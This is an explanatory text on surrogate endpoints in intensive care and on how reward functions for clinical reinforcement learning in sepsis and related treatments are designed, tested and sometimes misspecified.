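Treatment can also do harm by pushing a measure too close to normal, as happened with glucose. In 2001 a trial of 1,548 patients in a Belgian surgical intensive care unit found that holding glucose at healthy levels with insulin cut deaths in the unit from 8.0% to 4.6%, and many hospitals adopted the practice. NICE-SUGAR (2009) tested it in 6,104 patients, mostly in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. One group had a tight target of 81–108 mg/dL, close to normal. In the other, staff gave insulin only when glucose exceeded 180.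 The tight target lowered average glucose to 115 mg/dL, compared with 144 in the other group, but 27.5% of the tight group died within 90 days, against 24.9% of the other. Severely low glucose, which an average can hide, occurred in 6.8% of the tight group and 0.5% of the other, and may explain some of the extra deaths.

### Surrogate endpoints and the Prentice criterion

A **surrogate endpoint** is a measure that researchers use in place of an outcome patients care about. In CAST, the suppression of irregular heartbeats was a surrogate for survival. Surrogates are attractive because they are quick and sensitive. Pölkki, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* that intensive-care trials often fail to find a difference in deaths, and that the European Medicines Agency can accept surrogates instead, within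 certain limits.

The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate would have to do. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The central condition for this, usually called the **Prentice criterion**, is that once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome:

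$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

In other words, the treatment's whole effect on survival must pass through the surrogate. The surrogate must also correlate with survival, but this is a much weaker requirement, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that of 100 untreated patients with shock, 50 have a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg, and 10 of them die (20%). The other 50 have a lower pressure, and 20 of them die (40%). Higher pressure correlates with survival. Now a drug raises the pressure of 30 of the low-pressure patients above 65. Someone who trusted the correlation would expect 20% of the 80 patients now above 65 to die and 40% of the remaining 20, which makes 24 deaths instead of 30.

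But suppose that low pressure was only a sign of how severe the infection was, and that the drug does nothing about the infection. The 30 patients whose pressure it raised still die at a rate of 40%, so 12 of them die, and total deaths stay at 30. Pressure still correlates with death among treated patients, since 27.5% of those with a pressure of at least 65 die, compared with 40% of those below. But it fails the Prentice criterion, because a patient's risk also depends on whether the drug raised their pressure. Among patients with a pressure of at least 65, 20% die without the drug and 27.5% die with it.

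Gottesman and colleagues note that sicker patients in hospital records receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so a helpful treatment can look harmful unless the analysis accounts for how ill the patients were.

The criterion is very strict, because few treatments act through a single measurable route and no trial is large enough to prove that no effect bypasses the surrogate. Comparing patients who have the same blood pressure after treatment also undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, because the treated and untreated patients in that comparison may have differed before treatment. A surrogate can also meet the criterion for one treatment and fail it for another. Blood pressure might reflect most of what a fluid infusion does but not the harm from 546C88.

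### How far SOFA accounts for deaths in trials

A more practical test is to check across many trials whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also save more lives. In *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, de Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017) did this for 87 intensive-care trials. They calculated the treatment's effects on SOFA and mortality in each trial, then fitted a line through the results, a method called meta-regression.

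| How the trials used SOFA | Trials | Share of the mortality effects explained |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 87 | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 3% |
| Change from the patient's starting score | 25 | 32% |

The most popular version, the score on a fixed day, was almost useless for this purpose. Many treatments improved it while mortality got worse, or the reverse, and it did even worse when the researchers kept only the larger or better-designed trials. The change from baseline did much better, and de Grooth and colleagues concluded that it reliably reflects differences in mortality. That seems generous, because it explained only 32% of the effects. That figure also rests on only 25 trials of very different treatments, and the typical trial in the review had 64 patients.

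They also mistakenly equate a one-point difference in SOFA change with a doubling of the odds of death. The odds double per standard deviation, which was about 2.6 points, so one point multiplies them by about 1.3. A designer who used the published figure to convert SOFA points into deaths would overvalue the points considerably.

De Grooth and colleagues also describe how deaths can distort any average of scores over time. If six patients score 5 and four score 15, the average is 9. If a treatment kills the four sickest and the analysis drops them, the average falls to 5, which looks like an improvement. If the dead are instead given the maximum score of 24, the average worsens to 12.6. Few of the trials reported how they had scored patients who died or went home.

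Later work has not made SOFA a much stronger surrogate. Polok and colleagues compare the share explained, which is at most 35% for any form of the change score, with an 85% threshold that they attribute to the US Food and Drug Administration for surrogates in cancer trials. Ranzani and colleagues showed that SOFA-2 predicts death, and that the average score over a stay predicts it better than the first day's score. They did not test whether treatments that lower SOFA-2 also prevent deaths, so we cannot assume the 2017 result holds for SOFA-2.

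### Why clinicians cannot do without them

A doctor adjusting norepinephrine can't wait 28 days to learn whether the dose was right. Researchers face a milder form of this problem, because trials that measure deaths need many more patients. De Grooth and colleagues calculated that a trial needs 110 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference in SOFA change. Detecting the corresponding difference in deaths would take about 1,200 patients in each group, assuming the 28% death rate typical of their trials and the corrected odds ratio of 1.3.

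Some measures also matter in themselves. De Grooth and colleagues point out that organ failure is a harm worth preventing even when the patient would have survived it. Certain surrogates have also proved very reliable. In HIV, drugs that reduce the amount of virus in the blood also prevent illness and death, because the virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. Measures tend to be most trustworthy when they are this close to the cause of the harm or at a dangerous extreme, such as a glucose of 30 mg/dL in an unconscious patient, which justifies giving sugar without a trial.

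Trials can compare measures as guides to treatment. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK (2019) randomised 424 patients with septic shock to treatment guided by either capillary refill time or blood lactate. To measure capillary refill time, a doctor presses on a fingertip until it turns pale and counts how long the colour takes to return. More than three seconds suggests poor blood flow. By day 28, 34.9% of the capillary-refill group had died, compared with 43.4% of the lactate group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Lactate falls slowly, so doctors following it may have kept giving fluid to patients whose circulation had already recovered.

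ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025) followed, comparing usual care with a six-hour protocol in about 1,500 patients across 19 countries. The protocol aimed for a normal capillary refill time and used further checks, including pulse pressure and heart ultrasound, to choose between fluids and drugs. The analysis compared each patient in one group with patients in the other, first on survival, then on time on life support and then on time in hospital. Patients in the protocol group did better 1.16 times as often as they did worse (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.33). The advantage came mainly from shorter life support, since a little over a quarter of patients died in each group. Staff knew which group each patient was in and also decided when to stop life support, which could have affected the life-support result. The trial tested the whole protocol, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from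 the fingertip test. It does support using fingertip blood flow alongside blood pressure to guide treatment, as the doctor in the earlier example did.

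## Writing the reward: survival at the end or measurements along the way

A **terminal reward** comes once, at the end of a patient's course, usually based on whether the patient survives. An **intermediate reward** comes at each step, usually based on a change in a clinical measure. Patients care about survival, but a single result after days of treatment provides little information about the effect of any one dose. Intermediate rewards provide that information within hours, but the system may learn to improve the measure without improving the patient's health.

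### Which deaths to count

A reward for survival needs a time limit. The AI Clinician used 90 days. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) counted only deaths in hospital, because many things the records don't show can affect whether a patient is alive three months later. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) counted only deaths in intensive care, and *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) went back to 90 days. The last three studies all used sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, yet the share of patients who count as failures is more than twice as high with the 90-day limit as with intensive care deaths alone.

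| Deaths counted | Study | Patients or stays | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| In intensive care | Nanayakkara | 18,472 | 9.9% |
| In hospital | Raghu and colleagues | 17,898 | 12.9% |
| Within 90 days | Shirali and colleagues | 20,912 | 23.5% |

The studies used different rules for including patients (Nanayakkara left out anyone who died in hospital after leaving intensive care), so the figures are only roughly comparable. The figures still suggest that a large share of deaths within 90 days happen after patients leave hospital.

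Suppose that too much fluid damages a patient's kidneys, and she goes home on day 15 and dies of kidney failure on day 40. A reward for hospital survival wrongly counts her treatment as a success, while a 90-day reward includes her death. But if another patient dies in a car crash on day 40, the 90-day reward penalizes doses that had nothing to do with the death. Accidents like this average out over enough patients, whereas more data would not correct the mistake about the first patient. A reward for hospital survival also counts dying patients as survivors if the hospital moves them to a hospice.

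Discounting can penalize a later death more heavily than an earlier one. The system receives the reward at the last step of the record, which covers at most 72 hours, even if the patient dies weeks later, so a shorter record means less discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of −100 for a death within 90 days, the death of a patient in intensive care after 15 four-hour steps counts as −46. If another patient leaves intensive care after 12 steps and dies on day 80, that death counts as −54. At 0.99 the figures are −86 and −89, so the distortion is small. Without discounting it disappears, and the mathematics doesn't require a discount for records this short.

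### Crediting one dose for an outcome days later

A patient's record can contain 18 dosing decisions and only one outcome. If the patient dies, any of the doses may have contributed, or none. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Riachi and colleagues point out that all-or-nothing rewards make it worse and increase the amount of data a system needs.

The AI Clinician has little data on each treatment choice. Its 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations. Its 17,083 admissions, at about 13 steps each, contain some 220,000 decisions, or around 12 per combination. By comparison, a randomised trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that a dose raised survival from 80% to 81%.

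The recursion for action values helps because the system can separately learn which states a dose tends to lead to and how often patients in those states die. But the second estimate still depends on deaths, which are rare in the data. Nanayakkara divided records into 2.6 million hourly steps, only 0.07% of which ended in death.

Nanayakkara also showed that a neural network trained with +1 for leaving intensive care alive and −1 for death can value dying patients' states too highly. After Nanayakkara rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, the median for patients in the last 24 hours before death was above 0.75. The network could still have ranked the treatments correctly, since only the differences between the actions' values affect its choices, but a doctor would have little reason to trust it.

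Nanayakkara's alternative was to maximise the probability of leaving intensive care alive. If h(s, a) is the chance of dying during the next step, the value of an action is the expected product of the chances of surviving each step:

$$Q_S(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t} \bigl(1 - h(s_t, a_t)\bigr)\right]$$

If a patient faces risks of 1%, 5% and 2% over three steps and then leaves, the value is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 92%. The patient's own chance of survival effectively replaces a fixed discount factor. A doctor can understand a value of 92% more easily than a discounted sum of +100s and −100s. These values also separated dying patients from survivors much better. But their accuracy depends on a second model that estimates h, and that model has to be trained on the same few deaths.

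### When every survivor counts the same

A reward for survival alone does not measure how well patients recover. Nanayakkara notes that sepsis survivors often return to hospital and have shorter lives, and suggests accounting for their condition at discharge.

Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, reward a system that sets mechanical ventilators for ventilator-free days, a finer measure than survival and the main outcome in many trials. They argue that death depends too heavily on the underlying disease to measure the quality of ventilation. A patient who survives and spends 5 of the first 28 days on a ventilator scores 23, and one who spends 20 scores 8.

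Patients who die are difficult to score. Some trials give them zero. Yousuf and colleagues instead count the days between coming off the ventilator and death, to distinguish these patients from those who die while still on it. Few patients would agree with the resulting ranking, in which someone who comes off the ventilator on day 3 and dies on day 20 scores 17, more than twice the score of the survivor who needed the ventilator for 20 days.

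### Rewarding changes in SOFA and lactate

In a second paper from 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu and colleagues kept a terminal reward, +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not, and added an intermediate reward at every step:

$$r = C_0 \, \mathbb{1}(\text{SOFA}' = \text{SOFA} > 0) + C_1(\text{SOFA}' - \text{SOFA}) + C_2 \tanh(\text{Lactate}' - \text{Lactate})$$

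The prime marks the value at the next step. The constants are C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2.

The first term subtracts 0.025 whenever the SOFA score stays the same and is above zero. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Raghu and colleagues describe the reward as penalising high SOFA scores, but this term subtracts the same amount whether a patient's score stays at 2 or at 20.

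The second term takes away 0.125 for each point by which SOFA rises and gives 0.125 for each point by which it falls.

The third term does the same for lactate, but passes the change through the function tanh, whose output is close to the change itself for small changes and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. A rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by 1.52 points, a rise of 2 lowers it by 1.93, and no rise can lower it by more than 2. Raghu and colleagues used tanh to keep the occasional huge change in lactate from overwhelming the reward for survival.

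With these constants, lactate matters far more than SOFA. A fall in lactate of 1 mmol/L earns as much reward as a fall of 12 points in SOFA, which is half the scale. Even a change in lactate of 0.1 mmol/L, which could easily be measurement error, affects the reward more than a one-point change in SOFA. Raghu and colleagues chose the constants by trying several values and keeping the intermediate rewards small relative to the terminal one, rather than deriving them from data on how much each measure affects survival.

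Later researchers reused them anyway. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm for sepsis* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the learning algorithm but kept the formula, the constants and the ±15. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) uses the same constants, with 90-day survival as the outcome. Its printed formula also has C₂ where C₁ belongs, which is presumably a misprint, but copying it into code would give each SOFA point 16 times the intended weight.

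#### A vasopressor that works and lowers the reward

Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 62 and is on no drugs, which gives 1 point for circulation in the original SOFA. The doctor starts a low dose of norepinephrine. Four hours later the pressure is 72, but the patient now has 3 points because she is receiving the drug. If her lactate and other organ scores haven't changed, the reward is

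−0.125 × (3 − 1) = −0.25.

If the doctor had done nothing and the pressure had stayed at 62, the score would not have changed and the reward would have been −0.025. The successful treatment therefore gets a lower reward than no treatment. SOFA-2 gives 2 points for a low dose, which only halves the loss, to 0.125.

The loss is usually temporary. If the patient comes off norepinephrine a day later with a normal pressure, her circulation score falls from 3 to 0 and the reward is +0.375. But if the 72-hour record ends while she is still on the drug, the system never receives that reward. A fall in lactate of little more than 0.1 mmol/L within the first four hours can also hide the problem, because it would offset the difference in reward between treating and not treating.

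#### A lactate spike that earns points

Now suppose that a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, back to 2. The lactate term gives

- for the jump: −2 × tanh(4) = −2.00
- for the four falls: 4 × 2 × tanh(1) = 4 × 1.523 = +6.09

The total is +4.09, whereas a patient whose lactate stays at 2 throughout gets 0 from this term. Because tanh flattens large changes, one big rise subtracts much less than four small falls add. The opposite course, a slow rise followed by a sudden recovery, would total −4.09.

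Survival earns 30 points more than death (+15 instead of −15). Ignoring discounting, a policy that could produce this spike would earn more reward on average even if it raised the patient's risk of death by 13 percentage points. Three such spikes fit into a 72-hour record and would earn 12.3 points. The cap limits the reward for each step but not the total. Nobody has shown that a sepsis policy learned to do this, and doses of fluid and vasopressor give only rough control over lactate. But the formula could distort a policy that doesn't deliberately cause spikes, because it also gives too much credit to any treatment that doctors tend to start just after a sudden rise.

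### Rewarding a lower predicted risk

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided choosing measures and constants by hand. They trained a neural network to estimate f(o), the probability that a patient with current observations o will die, and rewarded each fall in the log-odds of death:

$$r = \log \frac{f(o)}{1 - f(o)} - \log \frac{f(o')}{1 - f(o')}$$

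If the estimated risk falls from 20% to 10%, the reward is 0.81. Peng and colleagues used log-odds because the probabilities varied over a fairly small range. But log-odds magnify differences near 0% and 100%. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% gives a reward of 0.70, while cutting it from 50% to 40% gives only 0.41, even though the second change would save ten times as many lives. This gives the system an incentive to concentrate on patients who were likely to live anyway.

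The reward had no separate term for actual survival. Without discounting, the rewards at each step add up to the predicted log-odds of death at the start minus those at the end, so the system is trained to make the predicted risk at the last reading as low as possible. The network that predicts this risk was right about 73% of the time. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their objective was low predicted risk rather than survival, and explain that they could not evaluate policies reliably using survival. Their best policy scored between 5.0 and 5.7, against 3.8 for the doctors, but this is a difference in predicted risk and doesn't measure how many more patients would have lived.

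Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, used the log-odds of death as a penalty at every step, instead of the change in log-odds. This makes the total penalty depend on how long the patient stays alive. A patient with an 80% risk of death has log-odds of 1.39, and that amount is added at each step she remains alive. Unless death carries a penalty of its own, dying early gives a lower total than staying very ill. Parbhoo and colleagues planned only five steps ahead, which limits the effect.

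### Penalising low blood pressure

In *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri rewarded 90-day survival and penalized mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. They compared this reward with one based on survival alone, using data from 20,496 intensive-care stays. With the penalty, the learned policy recommended less fluid for patients with low pressure and recommended high vasopressor doses more often. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for its estimated value was 88.64, compared with 86.01 for the policy trained on survival alone.

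The result is surprising because the penalty can only reduce a policy's score. If the estimates are right, the policy with the penalty must also be better at keeping patients alive. But no policy could do better on survival than one that truly maximised the survival reward. Either the system failed to find the best policy from survival alone, which would be a good argument for intermediate rewards, or the difference comes from error in the off-policy estimates. Drudi and colleagues take the first view. The shift towards vasopressors doesn't show which explanation is right, since a drug can raise blood pressure without helping the patient, as 546C88 did.

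### SOFA rewards in 2025 and 2026

Newer formulas still include SOFA. The system for brain injury that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2025 gives +50 for survival to 28 days and −50 for death, and subtracts 0.3 for each point SOFA rises between two-hour steps. The SOFA term is small in comparison. A 2-point rise lowers the reward by 0.6, as much as a 0.6-percentage-point increase in the risk of death would.

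Unusually, Zhang and colleagues left SOFA out of the state, even though the reward depends on changes in it. Other variables in the state, such as creatinine, platelets and the coma score, capture much of SOFA, but vasopressor dose isn't included, so part of the circulation score is missing. Two patients can then have the same recorded state even though one has a SOFA of 10 on norepinephrine and the other has a SOFA of 7 without it. The first patient's score has further to fall, so her treatment will tend to produce higher rewards in the following hours. If doctors generally choose higher blood pressures for patients like her, the system will credit the higher pressure with an improvement that comes from her higher starting score. The learned policy did choose pressures of 87.5–95 mmHg about six times as often as doctors did, though the study can't show whether the missing part of the score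 contributed to this.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated patients on which researchers can test treatment policies. In the sepsis version, the reward at each moment is minus a SOFA-like score, with smooth curves in place of the usual thresholds so that small improvements also count. The circulation part of the score depends only on the vasopressor dose, and the simulation doesn't include blood pressure. The reward also subtracts a separate penalty for vasopressors. In the equations that guide the simulation, the drugs raise lactate and reduce urine output. Any benefit from them would have to come from a neural network that corrects those equations using hospital records, in which the patients on vasopressors are usually the sickest. A policy tested in this simulation therefore has very little to gain from giving vasopressors to anyone.

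Rewarding a good state rather than improvement also favours long courses, because each extra step adds reward. Yousuf and colleagues gave up to 1 point an hour for keeping measures such as blood pH and oxygen within safe ranges, and subtracted 1 point an hour so that the system would not keep patients on the ventilator to collect points. The subtraction cancels the range reward, but they also gave the reward for ventilator-free days every hour, with nothing to cancel it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a patient who stays in range and comes off the ventilator after one day earns about 21 times the weight on that reward, compared with about 61 times after seven days. In the recorded data, longer episodes still had lower values on average (a correlation of −0.33), probably because few patients stay in range the whole time.

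Yousuf and colleagues had a good reason for giving the reward hourly. When they combined the safe-range reward with ±100 for survival or death at the end, the learned values barely correlated with time spent in the safe ranges (0.04), because the terminal reward was so large that the safe-range reward had little effect on what the system learned. With the reward for ventilator-free days given hourly, the correlation was 0.37.

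### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add intermediate rewards that cannot change which policy is best. The method is called **potential-based shaping**. The designer chooses any function Φ(s), the potential, that gives a number to each state. It might be minus the patient's SOFA score or, as Riachi and colleagues suggest, an estimate of the risk of death. At each step, the system receives the original reward R plus

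$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Whatever potential the designer picks, a policy that is best with the added rewards is also best without them, and vice versa. The proof is short. Over a course that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and last states appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential of every end state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Treatment cannot change this term, because it depends on the patient's condition before the first decision. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. The same argument applies from any later state s, where every action value changes by −Φ(s).

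The condition on the end state is easy to overlook. Here are two invented patients who both start with a SOFA of 8, with Φ = −0.125 × SOFA and no discounting:

| SOFA scores | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 6, end | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 8, 8, 12, end | 0 | −0.50 | +1.50 | +1.00 |

The final step gives more to the patient who ends up sicker because it returns what she lost earlier. The reward for survival or death then decides which course was better. If the designer leaves that step out, the totals are +0.25 and −0.50, and the system is also rewarded for a low SOFA score when the record ends. For most sepsis systems, the record ends at the 72-hour cut-off, when many patients are still in intensive care.

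Shaping is useful because it provides information about the outcome earlier. If the potential perfectly forecast the final outcome, each added reward would immediately show how much the last step had helped or harmed the patient. But only methods that approximate, such as neural networks, can benefit. The proof also applies to a table of transitions counted from hospital records, so a system like the AI Clinician, which solves such a table exactly, would recommend the same doses with or without shaping.

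### Testing the clinical formulas

A quick way to test whether a reward is potential-based is to follow a patient who leaves a state and later returns to it. Without discounting, the rewards over the round trip must add up to zero. None of the published rewards passes this test as written. Riachi and colleagues point out that neither Raghu's reward nor Peng's is potential-based, and checking the terms one at a time shows how far each reward is from that form.

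| Reward term | Potential it would need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu: change in SOFA | −0.125 × SOFA | Nearly passes |
| Raghu: SOFA unchanged | None works | Fails |
| Raghu: tanh of the lactate change | None works | Fails |
| Zhang: change in SOFA | −0.3 × SOFA | Nearly passes, but SOFA is not in the state |
| Peng: change in log-odds | Minus the log-odds of death | Nearly passes, but has no survival reward to preserve |
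| Drudi: pressure below 65 | None works | Fails |
| Parbhoo: log-odds at every step | None works | Fails |
| Wang: SOFA level and vasopressor dose | None works | Fails |

Raghu's SOFA term has the right form, except that it omits the discount factor and the final step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first omission lowers the reward for a patient with a SOFA of 10 by only about 0.01 points per step. The second takes 1.5 points more from a patient who ends with a SOFA of 12 than from one who ends with 0. This could be an improvement, because it distinguishes between survivors in good and bad condition. But the designers should decide how much that difference is worth and leave out the SOFA points that come from the drugs.

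The term for an unchanged score fails the round trip because a patient who stays at 5 loses 0.025 at each step, while one who alternates between 5 and 6 loses nothing overall. The lactate term also fails, because after the spike the patient is back where she started but has gained 4.09 points. An easy fix would be to apply tanh to the lactate level instead of the change, for example with Φ = −2 × tanh(lactate ÷ 4). The reward for any one step would still be limited to about 2 points, and a spike would earn nothing overall.

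Zhang's term has the same small faults as Raghu's and a more serious one. The proof assumes the potential is the same for every action in a given state. When the state leaves out SOFA, patients in the same state can have different potentials, and if doctors treat them differently, the added rewards no longer cancel.

Peng's reward is unusual because it includes no separate reward for survival. Correcting it by adding the discount factor and setting the final potential to zero would give every policy the same return. The reward can guide treatment only because it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

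The blood-pressure penalty is not potential-based shaping, whether it applies at every step below 65 or only when the pressure first drops, because nothing offsets it when the patient recovers. A potential-based version would give an offsetting reward when the pressure rose above 65 again. The rewards of Parbhoo and Wang fail the test for a similar reason, because they penalize how ill the patient is at each moment. Wang's reward also depends on the dose, and a potential cannot.

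A reward can fail the test and still be right. If an hour of low blood pressure is itself harmful, a designer may want to penalise it even in patients who survive. The problem arises when a designer adds a term as a hint about survival and doesn't notice that it has become a separate aim.

### Using measures only to rule treatments out

Shirali and colleagues reasoned that noisy measures such as SOFA and lactate may be too crude to identify the best treatment but good enough to identify bad ones. Their method, action pruning, has two stages. In the first, the system learns separate action values for survival and for each measure. It then draws many random sets of weights for combining these values, picks a good action under each set, and removes the actions it never picks. In the second, it learns a policy from the survival reward alone, choosing only among the remaining actions.

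An invented example with three treatments shows the difference from simply adding the rewards together:

| Treatment | Value for survival | Value for SOFA improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 |
| B | 36 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 0.5 |

C drops out because it is worse than A on both measures, so no weights can make it the best choice. A and B are each the best choice under some weights, so both can stay. The second stage compares them only on survival and picks A. A designer who instead added the two columns, counting each SOFA point as 3, would get 43 for A and 45 for B and pick B, even though its survival is worse.

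Shirali and colleagues tested this in a sepsis simulator with a reward of +100 for discharge and −100 for death. They hid this final reward in 90% of courses to imitate missing outcomes. When they added the intermediate rewards in the ordinary way, the results depended heavily on the weight given to them. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered the average return from 2 to −8, which was worse than using survival alone. Pruning gave stable results across the weights they tried. Ordinary learning could match it, but only with the right weight, which a designer would not normally know.

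The results on hospital records are less clear. The strictest pruning cut the 25 fluid and vasopressor combinations to about 4 per state, and the resulting policy had an estimated value of 66, against 52 for the doctors and 35 for the best version of the same algorithm without pruning. But the standard error was 19, so the lead over the doctors could easily be due to chance. In about half of all decisions, this setting also removed the treatment the doctor gave. The mildest setting kept the doctor's choice 95% of the time but left about 20 of the 25 combinations, and its policy had an estimated value of only 32.

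Unlike shaping, pruning doesn't guarantee that the best treatment stays available. The second stage has the right aim, but the first may already have removed that treatment. In the simulations, Shirali and colleagues drew weights that strongly favoured the intermediate measures. If they drew weights the same way for the hospital data, survival received on average 1/41 of the total weight, although its much larger scale partly made up for this. Pruning can also pass on a fault that the measures share. One of the combinations it removed most often was a high vasopressor dose with little fluid, which Shirali and colleagues call incoherent. Yet the sepsis guidelines allow clinicians to give fluid sparingly after the first few hours, and the AI Clinician also tended to recommend this. SOFA adds points for vasopressors but none for fluid, so the first stage may have removed this treatment because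 of how the score works rather than because it harmed patients.

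## Putting several medical aims into one number

A fall in SOFA is useful mainly because it suggests that a patient will survive. Patients want comfort for its own sake, along with few side effects and a short stay. The cost of treatment also matters. These aims can conflict. For example, a stronger cancer drug may shrink a tumour faster but make the patient sicker. To combine several aims in one reward, a designer has to decide how much of one aim is worth giving up for another.

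The usual tool is a weighted sum. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, write it as

$$R_w(s, a) = \sum_{k} w_k R_k(s, a), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Each R_k scores one aim, and its weight w_k sets how much that aim counts. Here is an invented example with two cancer treatments, scored from 0 to 100 on each aim:

| Treatment | Tumour control | Freedom from side effects | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
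|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 80 | 30 | 70 | 55 |
| Mild | 60 | 70 | 62 | 65 |

The system recommends the intensive treatment when tumour control has a weight of 0.8, and the mild one when the weights are equal. The two treatments tie at a weight of two-thirds, so a designer who chooses 0.7 over 0.6 changes the recommendation, perhaps without realising it.

A weighted sum also trades aims against each other at a constant rate. At 0.8 and 0.2, one point of tumour control counts as much as four points of side effects, whether the patient feels well or can't get out of bed. The rate also depends on the units. If a colleague rescored side effects on a scale from 0 to 10 and kept the equal weights, the totals would be 41.5 and 33.5, and the system would switch back to the intensive treatment.

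Rewards in published studies contain trade-offs between medical aims that few people would choose on purpose. *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a reward from OVISS, an earlier study of when to start vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor. The reward gives 1 point for each time step the patient is alive and subtracts 20 if the patient dies in hospital. It also gives 3 points for a fall in SOFA and 1 point each for a fall in lactate, a rise in low blood pressure to 65 mmHg and a cut in the norepinephrine dose.

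The points for seven falls in SOFA therefore outweigh the penalty for a death. In the records that Zou and colleagues used, a time step earned 2.13 points on average. At that rate, a patient who dies after 53 steps gets about 93 points, while a survivor whose record ends after 30 steps gets about 64. With their discount factor of 0.95, the totals are 38 and 33, so the patient who dies still scores higher. The point for lowering norepinephrine made more sense in OVISS, which dealt with vasopressin. The newer system also sets the norepinephrine dose, so it could earn points by raising the dose and then lowering it again.

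### Low glucose today, high glucose for years

An insulin dosing policy has to avoid both low glucose, which can make a person with diabetes unconscious within hours, and high glucose, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. The reward can't be based on the slow damage directly, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per day, damage ten years away counts for practically nothing, and few patient records cover that long a period. The designer has to penalise the glucose reading instead, and the shape of that penalty then determines the dose.

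Suppose a low dose leaves a patient at 180 mg/dL every day. A high dose brings her to 120 on nine days out of ten and to 50 on the tenth, which is dangerous. If the target is 110 and every mg/dL above or below it costs 1 point, the average daily penalties are:

- low dose: 70
- high dose: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15

The system picks the high dose. If each mg/dL below the target adds m penalty points instead of 1, the high dose's total penalty becomes 9 + 6m, which exceeds the low dose's 70 once m is above about 10. The system therefore still picks the high dose if the designer treats low glucose as five times as bad as high glucose, but switches to the low dose at twenty times. Squaring the distances from the target raises the threshold to about 13. Doctors agree that low glucose is worse, but that doesn't determine whether the designer should use 5 or 20.

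### When the weights change

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested how much such choices matter in sepsis. They trained policies for fluids and vasopressors under different designs, using data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients. Their baseline reward, much like Peng's, was the change in the predicted log-odds of death within 30 days. They compared it with long-term rewards that combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay. A constant, C, set the balance between the two, and at large values of C only survival time mattered.

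Every long-term reward led to high fluid doses more often than the baseline did. At C = 100, the policy recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. The policies also varied considerably with C.

Some of this variation is noise. Lu and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points, and the long-term rewards gave less consistent results than the baseline. For the long-term rewards, they also had to choose the best of the five runs by a different method. Lengthening the time step from one hour to four also affected the results, making the baseline policy recommend vasopressors 40% more often. But a hospital would receive only one of these policies, and researchers can't tell from the records which value of C is right. Zhao argues that when small changes in a reward produce very different policies, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not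 selected a winner". Researchers can look for this problem by re-scoring a finished policy under other weights.

#### A higher penalty and more resistance

Raising the weight on an aim doesn't always achieve more of it in practice. Lee and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, simulated 200 patients over 30 days. The system chose among three made-up antibiotics, and its reward combined treatment success with penalties for resistance, cost and adverse effects. The resistance penalty was

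$$\eta\,(\rho_i + 20\,\rho_p^2)$$

where ρ_i is the resistant share of the patient's own bacteria, ρ_p is the average share across the ward, and η sets the strength of the penalty. With η at 0.4, the ward ended with an average resistant share of 48%, compared with 63% under random prescribing, and 48% of infected patients were cured at some point, compared with 33%.

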